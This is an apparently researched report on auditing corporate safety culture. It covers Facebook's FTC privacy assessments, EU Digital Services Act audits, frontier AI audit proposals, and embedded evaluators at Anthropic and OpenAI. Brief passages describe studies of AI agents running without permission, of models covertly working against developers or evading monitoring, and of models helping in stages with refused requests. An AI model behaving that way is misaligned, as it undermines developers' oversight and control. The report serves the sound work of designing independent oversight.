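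The new order also makes some discretionary decisions easier to examine. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Facebook must record any procedure it knew would reduce a risk but chose not to adopt, and explain why. When a developer breaks Facebook's terms, the company may consider only the seriousness of the violation, the developer's malice or past record, and the law, so it may not consider advertising revenue. An assessor can now check whether the recorded reason for a rejected safeguard or a lenient penalty makes sense.

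Chopra complained that Facebook could still decide for itself how much information to collect, as long as it created "a paper trail". Michael Power's theory of auditing supports that worry, since managers can learn to write acceptable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. But once managers have written down a reason, an assessor can check it against emails, budgets and the memories of people who disagreed.

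The new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, first examined the programme over six months ending in April 2021. It based its evaluation on principles from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Protiviti thought the foundations of an effective programme were in place, but found "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial additional work (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*).

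Protiviti's criticisms came fairly close to addressing culture. In a letter accompanying the report, Facebook (2021) said it was responding to one of Protiviti's main observations by developing a company-wide "risk and controls" mindset, which it described as giving priority to rigorous compliance documentation. A company could do this without its engineers becoming any more willing to delay a product.

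The contrast with PwC suggests that criteria and independence matter, but it doesn't show how much, because Facebook had rebuilt the programme between the two assessments and a six-month-old programme was bound to have gaps.

Outsiders can't judge Protiviti's work closely either. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the published version of the assessment omits even how many documents Protiviti reviewed and how many people it interviewed.

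### When a candid report becomes evidence

In 2023 the FTC alleged that the gaps Protiviti had found at Facebook, by then renamed Meta, posed substantial risks to the public, and it proposed stronger restrictions. One would bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor was satisfied with its privacy programme (Fortune, *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations*, 2023).

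Meta replied that the FTC had acted just before the assessor was due to report on Meta's progress. In a later filing, Meta (2024) claimed that it had addressed all of the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment supported the programme's design. These claims are hard to check because much of the evidence is secret.

The FTC's response gave the assessor's report consequences that the early warnings at Stafford Hospital never had, but it also gave Meta a reason to be more guarded with the next assessor. The proposed restriction would add to the pressure because a private firm would in effect decide when one of the world's largest companies could launch a product. American nuclear operators avoided a similar problem by keeping their peer reviews confidential, but this limited public scrutiny.

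The FTC also complained about a mistake that no assessor discovered. In 2018 Facebook promised that apps a user hadn't opened for 90 days would stop receiving that user's private information. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, an engineer noticed on 16 June 2020 that the code let some of this data through, and Facebook notified the FTC on 29 June. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) stresses that the company found and fixed such errors itself, while the FTC treated the mistake as a broken promise to users. Both may be right, but someone assessing safety culture would learn more from the 13 days between the engineer's discovery and the company's disclosure than from a policy that encourages engineers to report bugs.

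### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies a similar idea to a whole industry. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. The companies must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks.

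The DSA doesn't limit how much election disinformation a platform may carry or specify how far a measure must reduce it. Legislators would have struggled to choose such limits because researchers still disagree about how much recommendation algorithms contribute to depression or political hostility. The effects may also differ between countries and change whenever a company alters its algorithm.

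Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The company still chooses its auditor. Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, while the law was still a proposal, that large platforms might capture the firms auditing them.

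The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and then gives an overall opinion, which can take three forms:

- **Positive:** the company complied with every obligation.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the company used.
- **Negative:** the company failed to comply with at least one obligation.

A company that receives comments or a negative opinion also gets recommendations. Within a month it must explain how it will carry them out, or justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response.

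One failure makes the overall opinion negative, so the number of negative opinions is a poor guide to which platforms are dangerous. Because the DSA also contains narrow duties, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements, a company with a few entries missing from its archive could get the same negative opinion as one that ignored a serious risk to children. The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful, especially those on risk assessment and mitigation.

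Auditors must reach these conclusions with "reasonable" assurance, which in their profession means high but not absolute confidence. That standard is hard to meet for a duty this vague. An auditor can be highly confident that an archive is complete because she knows what a missing advertisement would look like. But she could be equally confident that a measure is effective against political hostility only if she knew how much hostility there would have been without it.

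### How auditors handled "reasonable" and "effective"

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, wrote detailed rules that require auditors to go beyond a checklist and examine how a company identified and analysed its risks, and whether its measures address them. But the rules also require the company to supply the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can say so in a comment and still reach a positive conclusion.

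Most of the first audit reports came out in late 2024 and the second round in late 2025. Large accountancy firms did much of the work. EY, which audited Google's and Meta's services in the first round, divided the legal duties into smaller criteria and relied on the companies' own definitions for some terms the law leaves open. PwC took a similar approach at Facebook, but in these audits the law fixes the list of risks a company must consider, the auditor can object publicly to a definition, and readers can see much more of the report.

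Auditors could therefore test whether a risk assessment existed, covered the required subjects, followed a stated method and led to some action. They could also ask what evidence the company had used. These checks partly test quality, since an assessment that ignores elections or cites no data will do badly. They show much less about whether the company has underestimated a risk, because the auditor would need her own estimate to judge that. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their audits left out some of the most disputed questions.

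The Commission has shown how a supervisor can test the substance of a risk assessment. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary view that the shopping platform Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. The Commission thought Temu's assessment relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. It drew on a mystery shopping exercise, which found that customers were very likely to come across products that broke the rules, including baby toys and small electronics. A private auditor could also commission test purchases, if the contract and budget allowed it. Comparable tests for effects on elections or mental health would be much harder to design.

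### Whether the criteria get sharper

Defenders of these audits can fairly reply that early criteria are always rough. Company auditors also began without detailed accounting standards, and developed them over many decades as disputes and scandals exposed what was missing. Regular public reports let regulators compare how different platforms interpret the same duty, and the DSA requires an annual review of the most prominent risks and of good practice in reducing them. On this view, the first rounds partly serve to show what auditors should ask in later ones.

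There is some evidence that audit criteria are becoming more specific. The DSA requires platforms to give children a "high level" of privacy, safety and security, which an auditor could interpret in many ways. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines recommending, among other things, that children's accounts be private by default, which an auditor can check in minutes. Facebook's second order also replaced a general demand for reasonable controls with specific limits on how the company could treat developers who broke its rules.

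In both examples a regulator made the criteria more specific, and in Facebook's case only after a scandal. Two rounds of DSA audits are too few to show that auditors themselves are improving the criteria, or that two firms would now reach the same conclusion about the same platform. Clearer criteria also bring back the problem that the Braithwaites found in American nursing homes. Auditors who focus on checking default settings may neglect the open-ended question of whether children are safe. The same choice between vague and narrow criteria arises when an audit uses an AI developer's safety framework as its standard.

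Auditors also can't apply criteria based on past harm to a new product until the harm has occurred. The DSA partly addresses this by requiring companies to assess the risks before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching and liking videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and opened proceedings the same month. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The first round of audit reports didn't appear until later that year. An auditor could still use such a launch to examine a company's judgement, by checking whether the risk assessment came before managers decided to go ahead and whether it changed the product.

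## Proposals and laws for auditing AI developers

Frontier AI developers still largely write their own audit criteria, in safety frameworks that they can also revise, whereas a regulator eventually rewrote the criteria for Facebook's privacy assessments. Researchers have proposed several ways to audit AI developers, and legislators have begun to require some checks. The most ambitious proposals would have auditors interview staff and follow decisions as managers make them, but there is no agreement yet on how auditors should judge what they hear.

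### Auditing the company as well as its models

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines such an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep access to non-public information. Verification alone would be of little use if a company made only trivial claims, such as that it had thought about safety before releasing a system.

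Their main argument is that an auditor can be right about everything she examined and still wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways to make one:

- She tests the public chatbot, while staff use a riskier model internally with fewer restrictions.
- The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after she has finished.
- The components are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help with it in stages when software connects it to other tools.
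- The company protects its public service well but leaves its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where a thief could copy them.

To avoid these errors, an auditor has to know what else the company runs, who can change it and who makes the decisions. Brundage and colleagues add that she can judge how far to trust a document only if she knows who wrote it and what incentives the writer had.

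Boeing's 737 MAX is their example of what can happen when a company largely checks itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. By their account, the American aviation regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns, problems that no test of the aircraft could have revealed.

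The case for looking at the whole company is strong, but several of the people making it work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work or influence if audits became normal.

### What each level of audit would establish

Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues extend this distinction to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are very rough estimates.

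| Level | Time and cost | A conclusion the auditor could support | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system found no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas she didn't sample; secret training; skilled fraud |
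| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | The company trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

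They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 corresponds to the "reasonable" assurance that auditors of large online platforms must give in Europe. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They had arms control in mind for AAL-4, since the United States and China might one day want to verify each other's promises about AI.

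The levels are useful mainly because they would stop a company from presenting three weeks of tests as an assessment of the whole organisation. But much of what each higher level adds is a better way to rule out lies, and many of the people in earlier disasters weren't lying. Executives at Commonwealth Bank, for example, sincerely thought the bank was cautious. An auditor who confirmed every record at such a company would still need a way to recognise complacency.

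### Access to decisions and culture

At AAL-1, the auditor receives an organisation chart and signed statements from managers, and interviews a few key people about who reports to whom. The auditor would learn, for example, that the company has a safety lead, but probably not that the previous one lost the job after delaying a release.

At AAL-2, an auditor reads release checklists, decision records and logs of the concerns that staff escalated, and interviews people in the safety, security, policy and product teams about how they make decisions in practice. At AAL-3, the auditor reviews major decisions as they happen, can interview anyone relevant and has continuous access to internal messages about safety. AAL-4 adds short-notice inspections and interviews by several independent teams, and rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues also list board minutes,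 attendance at meetings and casual conversations as possible evidence.

Auditors would assess safety culture itself only at AAL-3, so if the leading developers followed the near-term recommendation, auditors would hear how staff made particular decisions but wouldn't necessarily assess the culture behind them. This may be a sensible place to start, and Dutch bank supervisors also begin with a particular decision.

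Brundage and colleagues say they know of no established precedents for assessing risk culture or internal processes. They apparently mean at AI companies, since bank supervisors have made such assessments for years. They class safety culture among the parts of an organisation that change more slowly, which auditors could examine once or twice a year, with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents. A fast-growing company might change faster than that. The departure of a safety lead, or a decision to overrule one, would be as good a reason for an extra review as a new model.

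They also want auditors to ask whether a company actively looks for "latent pathogens", faults that stay hidden until something triggers them. This is a better question than whether the company has a policy on faults, but they don't explain how to answer it. The footnote containing the question describes safety cultures as progressing from "pathological" to "generative". The Dutch air force squadron's survey was based on the same scale, and an auditor would need better evidence than a company's position on it.

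She could get some by searching for faults herself. Suppose the company has a list of 40 faults in its safeguards. A separate team, which hasn't seen the list, finds 20 faults, and 10 of them are already on it. The company had therefore found about half of what an independent search turned up. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

estimated total = (faults on the company's list × faults the auditors found) / faults on both lists

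This gives 40 × 20 / 10 = 80 faults, of which 30 are on neither list. The estimate is crude, because with only 20 faults from the auditors, the share that the company catches could be from about 27% to 73%. If both teams mainly find the easy faults, their lists will also overlap too much, and the estimate of how many faults remain will be too low. But the company couldn't improve its result much by adding trivial faults to its list, unless the auditors happened to find the same ones. The auditor could then ask what the company did about the 40 faults it found.

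### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which an outside reviewer would check whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep people safe if the company followed it. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

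The reviewer first has to decide how to measure each promise. The simplest way is to grade the framework's wording as it stands, which takes few resources but leaves a lot open to interpretation. She could instead grade how well developed each process is on a five-level scale. Or the company could turn each promise into controls that she marks yes or no. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and meeting after each release.

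Two reviewers would probably agree on whether the meetings took place. But the company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case if nobody there noticed that people were using the model in a new way. Facebook's privacy assessors had the same difficulty with their 61 controls. A reviewer could reduce this difficulty by picking one claim in the safety case and testing whether it is still true.

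Homewood and colleagues say that organisation charts and board minutes give no insight into a developer's culture. Process documents and approval emails show that a procedure exists, but they miss unwritten norms. Staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may also move sensitive conversations elsewhere. To learn how people actually work, they say, a reviewer needs interviews, meetings, informal conversations and walkthroughs that follow a piece of work from start to finish.

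Even in interviews, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, think that nothing will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Staff at an AI developer may also have a financial reason to keep quiet, since they may all gain if a release raises the company's value. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, so the interviews are still worth doing.

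The proposal describes several versions of the review, some more thorough than others. In the cheapest, a large accountancy firm would look only at high-level documents and grade the framework's wording directly. The review would not delay any release, and the company would announce only that it had taken place. The company could then truthfully advertise an independent review, even though the reviewer had no chance to see its culture. The middle version adds staff interviews and a firm that specialises in evaluating AI, because the accountants know how to conduct a review but have little experience of frontier models.

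### One clause from OpenAI's framework

Auditors check a company against the promises in its own framework, so any vagueness in those promises carries over into the audit. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements, subject to four conditions, if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards.

| Condition | Evidence that OpenAI complied | What remains a judgement |
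|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this | A dated analysis, finished before the decision | How much checking is "rigorous", and which safeguards are comparable |
| Lowering the requirements doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm | A written assessment, including any objections from staff | How much extra risk is "meaningful", and whether the estimate is sound |
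| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | A public notice | Very little, beyond whether the notice is clear |
| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this | Tests of both companies' safeguards | How to compare safeguards that work in different ways |

The auditor can settle the third condition in minutes. For the others, she can establish whether somebody did the analysis before the decision and whether anyone objected. She can't easily judge whether the analysis was right, because she may have complete access to OpenAI but none to its rival, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a small change in the chance of a rare disaster. She could also ask who first suggested using the clause. If the idea came from the sales team the week after a competitor's launch, she would learn something that the finished analysis might leave out.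 If OpenAI said it had never used the clause, she would need to check that nobody had quietly lowered the requirements anyway.

One reasonable argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards at one company may prevent little harm if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, objected that companies were making their promises depend on what competitors do. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of its models. An auditor would have to record such an override as compliant, since the framework allows it, and would need another standard to judge whether it was wise.

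Companies can also change their promises. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. If an auditor checked only the latest version, a company could remove a promise it was about to break and still be found fully compliant. Some revision is necessary, because companies make these promises before they know much about the dangers. OpenAI called its first set of risk thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. The auditor could at least report every change since the last audit and check whether a model was approaching a limit when the company changed that limit.

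### Internal auditors and a standards board

An internal audit team could follow these changes more closely than an external auditor. Jonas Schuett, one of Homewood's co-authors, has argued that frontier developers need such a team, which would report to the board instead of to senior managers. It could tell directors when risk controls weren't working and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could review itself before the external audit and fix what it finds. This would save time, but an auditor who saw the company only after these fixes would learn less about how it normally works, so she should ask to see the internal review as well.

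Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit is independent enough to reassure outsiders by itself. The same doubt applies to outside auditors whom the company chooses and pays. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to avoid depending on any single client, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying them that don't involve the audited company.

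Someone also has to decide what a good audit is. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argued that issuing more standards for AI audits could do harm because the standards would be inconsistent and soon out of date. They proposed a permanent board to keep revising audit methods as the technology changed. Brundage and colleagues want a body with more power over auditors, which would accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

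Such a body could find out whether AI auditors agree with one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might give a second auditor the same access and have her repeat the audit, and list agreement between auditors among the quality measures outsiders should track. The Braithwaites did something similar in Australian nursing homes. Repeat audits would be particularly informative for judgements about culture.

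However, more than 20 years after Enron, the accounting board's inspectors have repeatedly complained that auditors follow procedures and tick boxes in ways that could miss serious problems. A similar board for AI audits could improve its criteria only as fast as people learn what makes a developer safe. It might also prefer questions on which auditors already agree, such as whether a document was signed, to questions about safety culture.

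### What the rules require

The clearest reference to culture in current rules is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3 commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture. In its examples of such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and staff who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives. The examples also include anonymous surveys finding that employees are comfortable raising concerns, and managers acting on the reports they receive. The Future of Life Institute quotes another example, in which the company tells workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy.

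An auditor could confirm the annual notice from a single email. She could also check the survey if she saw the questions and each team's results. She would have to judge whether people can really challenge a decision. The code gives these only as examples, so a company can choose other ways to show that its culture is healthy. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for checking, and the Commission has been able to enforce the relevant parts of the AI Act since August 2026. The code calls for independent external evaluations only of models, so the company's own account is likely to be the AI Office's main evidence about culture unless the office asks for more.

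American states have approached the subject mostly through whistleblowing rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue them if they don't. These developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. It also protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities. Developers must provide an anonymous channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised one.

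An auditor could learn a good deal from these updates without asking anyone about culture, and much less from an empty file. If the updates read "under review" for eight months while the company released the model in question, she could ask about that delay.

Illinois's SB 315 has similar whistleblowing rules and will require annual audits from 2028. The audit requirement could make auditing routine, but Brundage and colleagues point out that current laws contain few substantive safety standards. Most require a company to have a policy but set few requirements for what it must achieve. Auditors who compare a company with its own policy will therefore face the same difficulty as with OpenAI's clause.

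New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents. It creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office could draw on the department's experience of questioning companies year-round. The history of bank examiners suggests that the office's effectiveness will depend heavily on whether its staff feel free to press unwelcome findings.

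At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An external auditor with direct access to a board committee could be useful, particularly if the auditor could meet its members without managers present, as Facebook's assessor does. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could refuse to answer an auditor's questions about its culture.

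### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has tried to judge companies' culture from the outside. Its summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then used this evidence to grade the companies, each covering only the areas they knew well.

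Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI scored 2.28 on a scale where 4 is an A, which the index lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, so small differences between grades shouldn't count for much. Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered. Because the index publishes only the averages of their grades, readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or whether a C came from one expert's B and another's D.

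The institute rated 29 features of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10, giving 0 where it had no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. OpenAI publishes its policy, so anyone can check its score, but Google's score depends on the company's survey answers. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0, which could mean that their policies are poor, private or nonexistent.

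None of the nine developers received any points for measuring whether its reporting system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how many people suffer retaliation. Some may collect such figures privately, and an auditor with access could ask for them.

The index also compares policies with conduct, for which public evidence is most informative. Meta's written policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Reporters and courts can reveal such cases without the company's cooperation. A lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence, and reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with no reported retaliation.

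It is also unclear whether the index is right to treat few leaks as a good sign. A company may have few leaks because managers deal with problems promptly, or because employees expect to be caught leaking. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

It does offer a more definite benchmark than the EU code. Under that benchmark, a company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. An auditor could easily verify the survey, but a company could meet the threshold even if the teams that matter most were afraid to speak. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, of whom 60 test models for dangerous abilities. If those 60 were afraid to speak and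 no one else was, 97% of staff would still agree. The auditor would need that team's results separately, but people in such a small team may not believe their answers are anonymous.

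## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute graded companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In early 2026, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, persuaded four developers to show it unpublished material. By November, METR and several other outside groups had agreements to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. These agreements determine whom evaluators may talk to, what they may read and what they may publish, and therefore how much they can learn about unwritten norms.

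### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies rather than individual models. Outside tests usually take place shortly before a release, but a company's staff also use models that aren't available to the public. METR designed its assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing.

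Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before answering. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose.

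The companies had no right to approve that final text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under earlier agreements METR had needed approval for some of its reports, so it gained some independence. It was also frank about what it had conceded:

- A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.
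- A company could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth began and left. The companies' right to leave also gave METR a reason to be tactful throughout. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs had a similar worry, although the law obliged Goldman to answer them.

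These concessions would weaken a study of culture more than they weakened METR's. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission, and it sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It examined the agents' motives, not the staff's. METR acknowledged that "interesting pieces of color" were removed from the report without a note because its conclusions didn't depend on them. An account of how a team reacted to an alarming test result might be cut for the same reason, since it would hardly change an estimate of what an agent could do. But it could be the best available evidence about the team's culture.

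### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would do the same. Six days later Anthropic announced an agreement with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Some of this work is red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this evaluation over five years.

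Anthropic described a purpose for embedded evaluation that was broader than Faculty's list of tasks. Evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, follow the decisions that govern how the company builds and releases models, and speak directly to staff. They could then "assess how a company operates", verify that it was keeping its safety commitments and identify its blind spots. An evaluator who did this would be studying discretionary practice. But the tasks Faculty listed were all tests of models and safeguards, and Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

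The October agreement with METR had clearer terms. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators could examine this material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as possible.

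Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the risk of models acting against human intentions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

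CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still require redactions in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. NDTV describes these subjects as off limits to METR altogether, so METR may not see some of the material that Anthropic could redact. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. However, Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to one of these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

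Evaluators studying culture could miss important evidence because of the exception for legally privileged information. Companies often ask lawyers to investigate complaints about managers or retaliation, and the resulting records may be privileged. An evaluator could then read the technical history of a disputed release without learning what happened to the person who objected to it.

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October. NDTV reported that Anthropic's other partnerships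 were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture therefore didn't yet have everything that Anthropic had described in September.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. An escort makes little difference to someone testing software, but an engineer is less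 likely to criticise a manager to an evaluator when an escort is present.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators, which it calls "embedded assessors". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research would investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR could set its own priorities within the agreed access, and it and OpenAI had preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring. Goodfire would study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of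 whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI said publicly that these assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. It offered the assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring records and discussions with the engineers responsible. None of the four assignments was to examine how OpenAI makes safety decisions.

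Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four, so they are the most useful to compare with the agreements at Anthropic.

| Term | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, their alignment and safeguards | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models undermine human control |
| Access | More limited than METR's in October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
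| Contact with staff | Anthropic said embedded evaluators would speak directly to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | More limited than METR's in October | No prior approval | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | Not yet settled publicly | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets and METR can publicly question | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |

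### Whom the evaluators can talk to

Apollo's contact with OpenAI's staff is limited to an approved list. OpenAI selects the people on it, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

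A manager's list of interviewees can mislead an evaluator even if the names are chosen in good faith. Suppose 100 people work closely on releases and managers have dismissed a safety concern from 20 of them. An evaluator who interviewed 12 of the 100 at random would have only about a 6% chance of missing all 20. Now suppose managers nominate people they find helpful and articulate, and only 5% of such people have had a concern dismissed. The chance that none of the 12 interviewees has had this experience rises to about 54%. In that case, the evaluator would hear 12 honest accounts and might well conclude that managers listen.

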